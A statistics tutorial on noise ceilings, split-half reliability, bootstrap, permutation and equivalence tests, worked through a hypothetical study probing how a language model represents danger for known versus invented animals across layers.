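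*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) states that this correction, as used for brain recordings, assumes that every repeat contains the same signal and that the noise is independent across repeats and has constant variance. Animals meet these assumptions less well than repeated recordings do. The formula also assumes that a curve is a simple average over items, whereas each point on the danger curve is a correlation. However, a correlation is close enough to an average that the noise variance roughly halves when the number of animals doubles.

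The same paper describes another method, which measures the noise variance directly from the spread among repeats, without splitting them. *AVID* (2026), a set of brain scans of people imagining scenes from sounds, used a version of this method. It had two responses to each stimulus, so its estimate was S / (S + E/2), where E is the noise variance of one response. This estimate has the same form as the equation for the full curve. The direct and splitting methods should give similar answers when their assumptions hold.

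*The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares how people and language models ground the meaning of concepts, offers a rare direct check on reliability estimates. It estimated the reliability of human data from 1,000 random splits of the raters and again from summary statistics, obtaining 0.909 and 0.916 for abstract words, and 0.968 and 0.969 for concrete ones.

### Working out the ceiling

If the known and novel curves had exactly the same true shape, their measured versions would still correlate at less than 1, because each contains noise. The ceiling is the correlation we would expect in that case.

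If the noise in one curve is unrelated to the noise in the other, the covariance between the measured curves is simply S. Noise makes their variances larger than S. Since reliability is the true variance divided by the measured variance, the measured variances are S/0.889 and S/0.75. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

ceiling = S / √(S/0.889 × S/0.75) = √(0.889 × 0.75) = 0.816

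The ceiling is the square root of the product of the two curves' reliabilities. It is roughly the average agreement measured between curves with identical true shapes, so the agreement in a particular sample of animals can exceed it by chance.

When the true shapes differ, noise shrinks their correlation by the same factor, an effect known as attenuation:

expected correlation = true correlation × ceiling

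If the full curves correlated at 0.57, the best estimate of the true correlation would be 0.57/0.816, or about 0.70.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used this formula to interpret a correlation of zero. They measured how much irrelevant text changed each model's accuracy on each of 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The average correlation between models was 0.00. The correlation between halves of one model's answers averaged 0.73 over the eight models, with a range of 0.60 to 0.87, and the corrected reliabilities were all at least 0.75. A true correlation of 0.30 between two models would therefore have shown up as at least 0.22. This indicates that the correlation was zero because the irrelevant text affected different questions in different models, not because the measured changes were mostly luck.

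Their evidence is weaker on the other benchmarks. They describe the corrected reliabilities there as comparable, but their results include correlations between halves as low as 0.22, which the formula corrects to only 0.36. A ceiling calculated from one well-measured benchmark doesn't apply to the others, and a ceiling for one model size or property may not apply to others either.

### Comparing halves without the correction

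The researcher can skip the Spearman-Brown correction if she compares curves from half-sized sets throughout. A curve from 20 known animals and one from 20 novel animals should correlate at about

√(0.80 × 0.60) = 0.69

if their true shapes are identical. This is the same test as comparing the full curves with 0.816, only with noisier curves. What she must not do is mix the two. If the full curves correlated at 0.70, they would seem to match perfectly against a benchmark of 0.69, but they would be well below the proper ceiling of 0.816.

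The half-sized version has an advantage in the matched design, where the hippopotamus and the drellin share a description. The ceiling assumes the noise in the two curves is unrelated, but an odd description can produce the same bump in both. Their correlation could then exceed the ceiling even if the true shapes differ somewhat.

To avoid this, she can split the 40 descriptions instead of splitting each set of animals separately. Each random split gives four curves: known animals with the first 20 descriptions, known animals with the other 20, and the same for novel animals. She then correlates:

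| Curves she compares | Expected result in the example |
|---|---|
| Known, first 20 descriptions, with known, other 20 | 0.80 |
| Novel, first 20 descriptions, with novel, other 20 | 0.60 |
| Known, first 20 descriptions, with novel, other 20 | 0.69 if the true shapes are identical |
| Novel, first 20 descriptions, with known, other 20 | 0.69 if the true shapes are identical |

No description now appears on both sides of a comparison, so shared oddities can't raise any of the correlations. This approach also requires fewer assumptions, because she no longer has to predict how reliable a larger set would be.

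### Sets of different sizes

The researcher may have to drop some obscure animals from the known set, leaving 24 known animals and 40 novel ones. The ceiling formula allows for this as long as each reliability refers to the actual size of its set. However, the smaller set will look less reliable simply because it is smaller. A more general version of the Spearman-Brown formula shows by how much. If r₁ is the reliability of a curve from a single animal, then for n animals

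reliability = n × r₁ / (1 + (n − 1) × r₁)

A reliability of 0.889 with 40 known animals implies that r₁ is about 0.17. With 24 animals, the reliability would be 0.83, and the ceiling would fall from 0.816 to 0.79. She should therefore compare the two sets at the same size before saying that one is noisier, either with this formula or by drawing random groups of 24 from the novel set.

Sets of equal size can also differ in reliability, and the difference may be informative. *AVID* found that responses in some brain regions were more reliable for vividly imagined stimuli than for faintly imagined ones. Familiar animals might similarly produce more consistent curves than invented ones. The ceiling takes such a difference into account without explaining why it occurs.

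### Mixed sets

The split-half method treats the animals in a set as interchangeable, but they may not be. For example, danger might become readable at layer 4 for famous animals and at layer 8 for lesser-known ones. The average curve would then describe neither group, and the correlation between halves would depend on how evenly the famous animals were divided between them.

The researcher could put the same number of famous animals in each half. This removes the noise caused by their uneven distribution, but it is appropriate only if she controls the mix in the same way when she compares known with novel animals. Plotting the two groups separately first would be better.

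One unusual animal can have a similar effect. If most splits give correlations near 0.8 and a few give values near zero, she should check whether the same animal is causing the low values and report the results with and without it.

### Flat curves and negative reliabilities

A reliability near zero makes the ceiling useless. Very noisy measurements can cause this, but so can a flat true curve, because reliability here measures how consistently a curve rises and falls, and a flat curve has no rises or falls to reproduce.

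This is likely to happen in the case the study is meant to detect. If the model relies entirely on recall, the novel curve should stay near zero, and its two halves would agree only by chance. With a ceiling near zero, the researcher could not say that the curves differ in shape, even though they would clearly differ in height, with known animals at perhaps 0.7 and novel ones at 0. She therefore has to look at the heights before she calculates any ceiling.

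When the true reliability is close to zero, the estimate can easily be negative. If only one of the two estimates is negative, the ceiling formula fails because it requires the square root of a negative number. Two negative estimates are more dangerous because their product is positive. If both sets had a corrected reliability of −0.5, the formula would give a plausible ceiling of 0.5 for two curves of pure noise.

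*AVID* set negative estimates of the signal variance to zero, which gives a ceiling of zero. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026), a comparison of language models with brain recordings, required a minimum reliability of 0.10, and only 18 of its 36 summaries met it. Even that threshold is lenient, because dividing a result by a ceiling of 0.1 multiplies its errors by ten. The researcher should choose a higher minimum before seeing the data, and should not use any set below it to answer questions about shape.

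### How certain is the ceiling?

The ceiling of 0.816 is an estimate that still depends on which 40 animals she chose, although averaging over 1,000 splits removes the effect of how she happened to divide them. The 12 layers provide fewer than 12 independent measurements, because neighbouring layers usually give similar readings.

Suppose the correlation between halves could plausibly range from 0.75 to 0.85 for the known animals and from 0.45 to 0.72 for the novel ones. The two low values give a ceiling of 0.73, and the two high values give 0.88. An observed correlation of 0.75 would exceed the lower ceiling but be well below the higher one.

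The bootstrap is a common way to estimate such ranges. It draws many new samples from the original items, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each sample. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang resampled their questions this way and got a range of 0.68 to 0.78 for gpt-5.4's correlation between halves on MMLU-Pro. This worked because they had split the answers within each question. When the split is between animals, copies of the same animal can land in both halves of a resampled set and inflate their agreement. The researcher can instead leave out one animal at a time, recalculate the ceiling each time, and use the variation to estimate its standard error.

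### What published studies split

The size of a published reliability means little without knowing what the study split:

| Study | What it split | Number of splits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Koyejo and Yang | Repeated answers to each question | 200 | 0.73 on average, uncorrected |
| *The Grounding Gap* | Human raters | 1,000 | 0.909 and 0.968, corrected |
| Chen and colleagues | Human participants | 1,000 | 0.847 and 0.900, corrected |

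The split can also involve repeating a whole analysis. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used the answers of about 100 language models to estimate properties of test questions in several languages. Their estimates of discrimination, or how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, barely agreed across languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10.

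To check for noise, they split the 102 models that had answered a set of maths questions into two groups of 51 and repeated the estimates for each group. Within one language, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average, which the Spearman-Brown formula would raise to about 0.76 for all 102 models. Noise therefore can't explain why the correlation between languages was only 0.10. They used only three splits per language, but the gap is so large that more splits would hardly change the conclusion.

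### Ceilings based on agreement between people

Studies that compare language models with brains often base the ceiling on agreement between participants. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 906 images. They calculated how much each person's brain responses differed between every pair of images, then correlated each person's pattern of differences with the average pattern.

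The ceiling can be estimated by correlating each person's data with the group average. If the average includes that person, the correlation is too high because the person's own noise affects both sides of the comparison. Leaving the person out usually makes it too low, because the average then covers fewer people. Bavaresco and colleagues used the two versions as upper and lower bounds, and found that language model representations of image captions accounted for less than half of the explainable variation.

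This method doesn't transfer directly to the animal study. The equivalent would be to correlate each animal's curve with the average of the other 39. In the running example, a single known animal has a reliability of about 0.17, so this correlation would be only about 0.38. That is a reasonable ceiling for predicting one animal's curve, but the researcher wants to compare averages of 40 curves, which are much less noisy.

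Other studies calculate the ceiling from both agreement between people and agreement between models. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared human ratings of how authentic images looked with the predictions of neural networks. It trained ten versions of each network and used the average correlation between their predictions as the network's reliability. The ceiling was again the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. The animal study used only one language model, so its ceiling does not account for how the curves might differ if the model were trained again.

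Researchers disagree about whether to divide results by the ceiling. Bavaresco and colleagues did so when they compared patterns of differences between images, but not when they predicted the activity of individual points in the brain, because they were concerned that division would confuse data quality with effect size. Ryskina and colleagues found that language models predicted brain regions better when those regions responded consistently to the same concept in sentences, pictures and word clouds. Less noisy regions could score higher on both consistency and prediction, so they repeated the analysis with an adjustment for the noise ceiling, and the overall trend remained.

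For the animal study, it is safest to report the raw correlation, both reliabilities and the ceiling. Correlations of 0.40 under a ceiling of 0.50 and 0.72 under a ceiling of 0.90 are both 80% of their ceilings, but the second is much stronger evidence about the curves.

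## Testing whether the curves differ

Suppose the full curves for the known and novel animals correlate at 0.78. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.816 gives 0.96, which suggests the true shapes are almost identical. If the curves correlated at 0.45 instead, the corrected value would be 0.55, and the shapes would seem to differ. Either impression could be wrong, because another 40 pairs of animals would give a different correlation and ceiling.

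### An interval for the corrected correlation

What the researcher can conclude depends on how much the corrected value could vary (all the intervals here are invented):

| Observed correlation | Corrected | 95% interval | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.91 to 1.01 | The shapes are very similar |
| 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.55 to 1.20 | The shapes may be similar or quite different |
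| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.85 | The shapes differ |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 to 1.10 | The shapes may differ, but noise could explain the result |

She can get such an interval from a bootstrap that recalculates both the correlation and the ceiling in every sample. The copies of an animal must not end up in both halves, so she keeps them together:

1. Draw 40 descriptions at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed. Each description brings its known and its novel animal with it.
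2. Divide the descriptions at random into two groups, with all copies of a description in the same group.
3. Compute a known and a novel curve from each group. Correlate known with known, novel with novel, and known with novel across the groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for many divisions and average each kind of correlation.
5. Divide the known-novel average by the square root of the product of the other two.
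6. Repeat everything a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

A draw of 40 contains only about 25 different descriptions, so these curves are noisier than the real ones. But the extra noise lowers all three correlations, and most of its effect cancels in the division. The method also avoids the Spearman-Brown correction, which has trouble with strongly negative splits. That trouble is worst when each split is corrected before averaging, which is the order *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* recommends.

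Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) dealt with a similar problem in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* when comparing brain recordings with models. They resampled the stimuli so that their conclusions would extend to new stimuli. Their analysis used the distance between every pair of stimuli, so they left out the distances between copies of the same stimulus created by resampling.

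The spread across random divisions of the same 40 pairs doesn't include variation from the choice of animals, so it cannot replace this interval. *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* (2026), a study of brain recordings, treats such spread as variation from the random draws, not as a confidence interval.

Treating the ceiling as exact also makes the interval too narrow. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (Moss, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.60 and two reliabilities of 0.5. The usual formula treats the reliabilities as known and gives an interval of 0.95 to 1. Allowing for uncertainty in them gives an interval of 0.84 to 1.

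The corrected value in that example is 1.2, which is impossible for a true correlation but normal for an estimate. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, simulated a brain cell whose true responses matched a model's predictions perfectly. Their estimate of the squared correlation exceeded 1 about half the time, as it must to be right on average. The researcher should therefore keep values above 1 in her calculations.

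Pospisil and Bair also found that ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than intended. They had resampled only four repeats of each stimulus, and the resampled estimates tended to be too low. But Moss cites earlier work in which bootstrap intervals for corrected correlations performed well. A bootstrap may work for 40 pairs of animals, but she should check this with a simulation.

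If she also wants her conclusions to hold for new human raters, she has to resample the raters too. Schütt and colleagues show that simply resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times. They correct for this by combining three bootstraps:

variance = 2 × (variance from resampling animals + variance from resampling raters) − variance from resampling both

Suppose animals contribute 4 units of variance, raters 1 and noise 2, so the correct total is 7. Resampling animals alone gives 6 and resampling raters alone gives 3, because each includes the noise. Resampling both gives 11. The formula returns 2 × (6 + 3) − 11 = 7.

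### Shape, level and amplitude

Even a perfect correlation can hide a large difference. Take these two curves over five layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Novel | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The curves for known and novel items correlate at exactly 1, but the novel curve is half the height of the known one at every layer, and the mean gap between them is 0.22.

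Curves can differ in level, which is their average height, in amplitude, which is how far they rise and fall around that average, and in shape, which is what remains once level and amplitude are equal. If m is a curve's mean across layers, s its standard deviation across layers and r the correlation between the curves, then

mean squared gap = (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)² + 2s₁s₂(1 − r)

The three terms measure the differences in level, amplitude and shape. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.215 and 0.108, so the terms are 0.0484, 0.0116 and 0. They add up to 0.06, the average of the five squared gaps. About four fifths of the difference is in level, and the rest is in amplitude.

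Noise inflates these terms in real data, so the researcher needs a separate test for each property.

**Level.** She subtracts one curve's mean from the other's and bootstraps the descriptions to get an interval. An interval that excludes zero indicates a difference. She also has to check how reliable the human ratings are. The formula in *A standard for test reliability in group research* implies that attenuation multiplies every point on the curve by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Suppose the probe's readings would correlate at 0.60 with perfect ratings in both sets. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.95 for known animals and 0.70 for novel ones, the measured correlations would be 0.58 and 0.50. She could then mistake the raters' disagreement about novel animals, such as the drellin, for a weakness in the model.

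**Amplitude.** The standard deviation of a measured curve includes noise, so a noisier set's curve appears to rise and fall more. If both curves had a measured standard deviation of 0.20, the reliabilities of 0.889 and 0.75 would imply true values of about 0.19 and 0.17. The covariance between curves from two halves of a set estimates the true variance more directly, because the halves share the true curve but not the noise. She takes the square root of this covariance for each set, divides one by the other, and checks whether the ratio's interval includes 1.

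**Shape.** This is the test based on the corrected correlation. An interval that lies entirely below 1 indicates a difference in shape.

### Curves that rise together

A high correlation may also say little about danger, because many properties become easier to read in later layers. Suppose each true curve consists of a trend common to all properties, with variance C across layers, and a part of its own, with variance D. If the two curves' own parts are unrelated, the true correlation between the curves is

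C / (C + D)

With C = 0.04 and D = 0.01, this is 0.80. The ceiling can't correct for it, because the trend is real and appears in both halves of each set.

A shared trend can also produce a high correlation when one curve lags the other. For example, a novel curve of (0.00, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70) lags a known curve of (0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.60) by one layer, yet the two correlate at 0.89. Their changes from one layer to the next correlate at −0.33, mainly because the known curve falls at the end while the novel one keeps rising. These changes are much noisier than the curves, so their correlation needs its own noise ceiling.

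To see how much of the correlation comes from a general trend, the researcher could measure an unrelated property on the same animals. For example, she could add a habitat, such as a river or grassland, to each of the 40 descriptions, keeping it unrelated to danger, and then train a habitat probe and measure its curves. If the danger curve for known animals correlates at 0.75 with the habitat curve for novel animals, the 0.78 between the two danger curves is weak evidence of anything specific to danger. Because the habitat and danger curves may differ in reliability, she should correct both correlations for noise before comparing them.

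She can also remove the trend by subtracting the known habitat curve from the known danger curve and the novel habitat curve from the novel danger curve. Subtracting the same habitat curve from both danger curves would add its noise to both results, and shared noise can raise a correlation, as *Accounting for biases in the estimation of neuronal signal correlation* (2021) points out for brain cells. After subtracting, she has to recalculate the ceiling. The subtraction may also remove something of interest, since danger and habitat both have to be read from the description.

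Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used a similar comparison to find out what a model might learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They grouped the pairs by topic and looked for concepts that were more active in the preferred responses. A concept could pass this test in every topic only because preferred responses tend to be longer, so they compared the difference in each topic with the difference in the rest of the data instead of with zero.

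### Why 12 layers are not 12 observations

Statistical software will readily calculate a p-value for a correlation across 12 layers, but it will treat them as 12 independent observations, although neighbouring layers usually give similar values. A rough formula for the effective number of observations, when neighbouring points in both curves correlate at a, is

12 × (1 − a²) / (1 + a²)

If a is 0.7, this gives about four independent points. With four points, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.58 for 12 points.

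Slowly varying noise causes a related problem for the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* assumes that noise at one point in a recording soon becomes unrelated to noise at later points, and warns that slow drifts can cause errors that shrink slowly or not at all as recordings get longer. Its smallest data set had 100 points per curve, so its guarantees for long recordings give little assurance for curves of only 12 layers.

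The solution is to resample animals rather than layers, because the 40 descriptions stand for many others she could have written, while the 12 layers are all the layers the model has. Whenever she draws, splits or relabels an animal, she should keep its values at all 12 layers together.

She should also avoid testing each layer separately at the 5% level. With 12 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Correlation between layers lowers that chance, but by an amount that is hard to predict.

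### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how much the two curves would differ if the labels "known" and "novel" didn't matter. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) lists shuffling labels among the standard ways to do this in brain research. In the matched design, the researcher should swap labels only within pairs. For each pair, such as the hippopotamus and the drellin, she tosses a coin to decide whether the two animals swap labels. After going through all the pairs, she recalculates both curves. Each shuffled set still contains every description once, whereas shuffling all 80 animals freely could put both versions of a description in the same set.

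There are about a trillion ways to choose which of 40 pairs to swap, so a researcher might use 9,999 random ones. The p-value is then the share of all 10,000 differences, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

The shuffles can also test all the layers at once. For each shuffle, the researcher records only the largest gap at any layer. A real gap that is larger than 95% of these is significant even after allowing for the search across layers, and the method automatically accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers.

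Restricting the shuffle preserves whatever the researcher has already balanced. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the hidden states for a word such as "walk" used as a verb contain something beyond what they share with "walk" as a noun and with other verbs. They removed both shared parts, then trained a probe to tell each word's two uses apart. For comparison, they shuffled the labels within each word, so every word kept the same number of uses in each class. In the largest model of each of two families, the probe told noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

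A permutation test assumes that the two sets are interchangeable in every respect, so a significant result doesn't have to mean that their shapes differ. Suppose the novel curve has the same true shape as the known one but half the amplitude, and the reliabilities are still 0.889 and 0.75. The unshuffled curves should correlate at about 0.816. Each shuffled set would mix known and novel animals, and if every curve were a simple average over animals, the shuffled curves would correlate at about 0.84. The unshuffled correlation would tend to be slightly lower than the shuffled ones, so the test would give false positives for a difference in shape too often. She could equalise level and amplitude before shuffling, but she would have to estimate both from noisy data, so the test would be only approximate.

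### Showing that the curves are similar

A test that finds no difference doesn't show that the curves are similar. With five animals in each set, almost any test would find no difference. To claim similarity, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

She fixes a margin, such as a level gap of 0.10 in either direction. She then runs two tests at the 5% significance level, one against a gap of +0.10 or more and one against a gap of −0.10 or less. Both tests reject exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies between −0.10 and +0.10. If the interval is −0.02 to 0.06, she can claim that the levels are equivalent within 0.10. She could not claim equivalence within 0.05 from the same interval, so she must choose the margin before she sees the curves.

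The researcher should choose a margin based on what would change her conclusion. The curve for known names with empty descriptions shows how well recall alone can do. If its average height were 0.40, a margin of 0.10 would mean ignoring any difference smaller than a quarter of that height. For shape, she might require the lower end of the 90% interval for the corrected correlation to be above 0.90. She also needs a margin for amplitude, such as a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

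The two kinds of test can give four combinations of results:

| Difference test | Equivalence test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | Fails | The curves differ, possibly by enough to matter |
| Significant | Succeeds | The curves differ, but by too little to matter |
| Not significant | Succeeds | The curves are similar within the margin |
| Not significant | Fails | The data cannot settle the question |

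Demonstrating similarity usually takes more animals than people expect. Suppose the standard error of the level gap is 0.06 with 40 pairs, an invented figure, and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. A normal approximation then gives these chances of success:

| Pairs of animals | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 | Chance of showing equivalence within 0.10 if the true gap is zero |
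|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38% | 2% |
| 80 | 65% | 52% |
| 160 | 92% | 91% |

With 40 pairs, she would almost never be able to show that the levels match, even if they matched perfectly.

### When agreement with the ceiling means little

Low reliability makes this problem worse. Suppose both curves have a reliability of only 0.33, so the ceiling is also 0.33, and the observed correlation is 0.30. That is 90% of the ceiling, which sounds like close agreement. But look at what different true correlations would lead her to expect:

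| | True correlation 1.0 | True correlation 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.816 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Ceiling of 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

With the lower ceiling, a little chance variation could make moderately similar curves look identical, and noisy curves vary a lot by chance. Pospisil and Bair found many recordings of brain cells so noisy that the interval for the squared correlation ran from 0 to 1. In some modern data sets, up to about 40% of the recordings failed a lenient quality test.

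The estimated ceiling can also be biased when the true curve is weak or short. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* found that replacing negative reliability estimates with zero raises the average ceiling, because it removes underestimates but keeps overestimates. An inflated ceiling makes the curves look less similar than they are. The researcher should therefore count the bootstrap samples with negative reliability instead of setting those reliabilities to zero. If there are more than a few, she should not draw conclusions about shape.

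In other cases the estimated ceiling is too low. In brain research this happens when repeats of the same stimulus produce genuinely different responses, which the split-half method treats as noise. The paper then recommends reporting a range from the raw score to the corrected score, capped at 1, which here would be 0.78 to 0.96. This range accounts for uncertainty in the ceiling but not in the choice of animals, so it can't replace the bootstrap interval.

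### Testing the method on simulated data

Each of these tests relies on assumptions that 12 related layers and 40 pairs may violate. The most direct way to check a test is to run it on simulated data where the right answer is known. In Pospisil and Bair's simulations, for example, one published correction based on split halves returned an average of 1.04 when the true squared correlation was 0.5.

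Houghton and colleagues validated their split-half measure on simulated data. The measure estimates how much of the variation in hidden states comes from the word, from its class, and from the particular combination of the two. They estimated each part separately in two halves of the data and multiplied the two estimates, so that noise in one half would not reinforce noise in the other. For the validation, they ran 252,000 simulations, each time generating artificial hidden states with known contributions from each part and analysing them as if they were real. They varied the number of words, the number of observations, the length of the hidden states and the amount of noise.

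The method recovered the planted values closely. With 24 observations per word and class and hidden states at least as long as those of the real models, a planted combination effect of 0.100 produced a median estimate of 0.1007. When there was no such effect, the method falsely detected one about 5% of the time, as intended. However, the false-positive rate for the class effect reached 14% in the shortest hidden states, which had only eight numbers.

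They had also trained small neural networks on artificial languages. The method detected a combination effect in many networks even when the language contained none, including in 45% of such runs with the more flexible of two network types. This would have looked like a high rate of false alarms without the simulations, which made it reasonable to conclude that the networks had created the effect themselves.

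Their intervals show the spread across 200 redraws of the split, which *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes* does not accept as a confidence interval. The simulations justify the rule for the measure and conditions that Houghton and colleagues tested, but they don't show that the spread across splits would work for animals.

The researcher can build a similar simulation from her own data:

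1. Choose a true curve for the known animals and one for the novel animals.
2. Take the noise from real animals, keeping each animal's deviations at all 12 layers together, so that neighbouring layers remain related.
3. Run the complete analysis, including the bootstrap, on thousands of simulated data sets.
4. Use identical true curves to find out how often the test reports a difference that doesn't exist.
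5. Repeat with differences she would want to detect, such as a two-layer delay, half the amplitude, or a level gap of 0.10.
6. Increase the number of animals until the test detects these differences often enough, say 80% or 90% of the time.

She also needs to simulate curves that differ by slightly more than her equivalence margin, since a good equivalence test should call these curves similar no more than 5% of the time. She can estimate the noise for her simulations from a pilot study with other animals, which lets her choose the sample size before the main study.

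Simulated noise may still be too simple, so Schütt and colleagues also tested their methods on real recordings. They treated a large data set as the truth and checked whether conclusions from smaller parts of it matched those from the whole set. A researcher with several hundred known animals could do the same by drawing sets of 40 from them.

### Requiring the effect in both halves

A researcher who examines many properties, layers or models will find some differences by chance. One safeguard is to keep only effects that appear in two separate halves of the data. When Bhalla and colleagues searched for links between topics and concepts, they recalculated every effect in each half of their data and kept those with the same sign in both. The resulting rankings agreed well with how the model changed after training (R² = 0.9), although this agreement doesn't show how much the split-half filter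 contributed.

The same-sign rule is a weak filter, because a nonexistent effect will have the same sign in both halves half the time. A stricter rule requires the effect to be significant in each half and to have the same sign in both. If each half uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, a nonexistent effect passes about once in 800 times (0.05 × 0.05 / 2).

The strict rule, which requires detecting the difference in both halves of the data, also misses many real effects. If a test on all the animals has an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the same test on half of them has about a 51% chance, and the chance of detecting it in both halves is about 26%. For a single planned comparison, using all the data is better. For an open-ended search, a researcher could look for differences in one half and test only the most promising ones in the other.

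The researcher should split the animals into two halves once, before looking at the results, and keep both versions of a description in the same half. The halves still share the same language model, probe and sentence frame, so if invented names have an odd spelling that affects the probe, the effect will appear in both.

### What to report

- The number of known and novel items, and whether the analysis resampled, split or shuffled items, descriptions or raters.
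- Both curves in full, with an interval at each layer.
- The raw correlation, both reliabilities, the ceiling, and the corrected correlation with its interval.
- Separate results for level, amplitude and shape.
- The correlations with the curves for an unrelated property.
- The equivalence margins, the reasons for them, and confirmation that the researcher fixed them in advance.
- The false-alarm rate and the chance of detecting a meaningful difference, both from simulations.
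- Any sets or bootstrap samples whose reliability was too low to use.

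## What a match or a difference shows

The curves for known and novel animals may match, have the same shape at different levels, or differ in shape, or the novel curve may stay near zero. Even when the result is clear, each outcome has several possible explanations, and only some of them involve recalling that an animal is dangerous.

### When the curves match

If the curves agree in level, amplitude and shape, the probe decodes danger as accurately for the drellin as for the hippopotamus. This is good evidence that the model can infer danger for an animal that was not in its training data.

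A result that holds on unseen material can also resolve a suspicion of memorisation, as in a dispute about reading times. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, so researchers try to predict reading times from a word's surprisal, which measures how badly a language model predicts that word, as loss does for a whole text. But surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. One suggested explanation was that larger models had memorised the test texts, many of which are online, and so predicted them much better than human readers could.

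Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this in two studies in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*. The first used five collections of texts with reading times, including newspaper editorials and chapters of an Agatha Christie novel. They searched two training sets, the part of the Pile used for Pythia and a public imitation of GPT-2's data, for the longest stretch of each passage that appeared there word for word. Only one collection had passages that appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times.

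In the second study, they trained three new models, with 28 million, 70 million and 162 million weights, on data that had no more than 11 consecutive tokens in common with any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well in all five collections, so leaked texts aren't the cause of the effect. The team then deliberately trained the models on the texts for 5 or 10 steps. The larger models learned the texts faster, which made the effect stronger, so leakage would exaggerate it.

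The new models were small, so leakage could still have contributed to the results for much larger ones. The search for exact matches also misses paraphrases. Oh and colleagues suggest that larger models predict names and rare words better because they have learned more complex associations between words. Using a learned association, such as which words tend to follow a politician's name, is also a kind of recall, even if the passage was not in the model's training data.

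The same gap remains in the animal study. The drellin is new, but the model may rate it as dangerous because its description resembles what the model has memorised about hippopotamuses. To test this, the researcher can write descriptions that resemble one kind of animal but imply a different rating, such as "a huge grey river animal with tusks that lets children ride on its back". One group of people rates each description, and another rates the real animal that the description most resembles. The analysis is the same as for the conflict condition.

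The model may also be recalling genre conventions. In adventure stories, a large animal that charges is nearly always a threat. To test this, the researcher can put the same description in an adventure story, an encyclopedia entry and a zoo leaflet. If people's ratings stay the same but the probe's readings change, the model is relying on the genre.

A match also doesn't rule out the use of memorised facts about the hippopotamus. The model may both recall the danger and infer it from the description, which would give the same result. The conditions that use known names alone or with contrary descriptions can reveal this recall.

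### Recall after a change of names

Memory of a known item can survive the loss of its name, as Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, found with television series, films and novels. They gave three models 200 excerpts from 40 works and asked which work each one came from. They then repeated the test with different character names:

| Names in the excerpts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
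|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Placeholders such as "P0" | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| Other names from the same culture | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Names from another culture | 40% | 24% | 32% |

Even with names from another culture, the models identified a quarter or more of the excerpts in most cases. A researcher who renamed familiar characters and found matching curves could not treat the renamed characters as novel without first dropping every excerpt that the model still recognised.

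Jiang and Ferraro first tried to separate verbatim memory from gist memory with prompts, in a task where the model has to guess who is speaking in a television script. One prompt told the models to retrieve the names directly from memory, and another told them to use relationships, events and personality. The first gave about the same accuracy as an ordinary prompt, while the second lowered accuracy by roughly 10%. They conclude that the models normally rely on verbatim memory. However, nobody can check that a model follows an instruction about which memory to use, and the second prompt may just have been less helpful.

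Their larger test changed the names in six tasks about characters. The scores fell by these numbers of points:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who is speaking | 46.2 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| Identify roles in a crime series | 17.2 | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Summarise an episode | 8.8 | 14.2 | 16.3 |
| Work out which character a word refers to | 8.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| Judge a character's personality | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
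| Answer questions about a dialogue | 5.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

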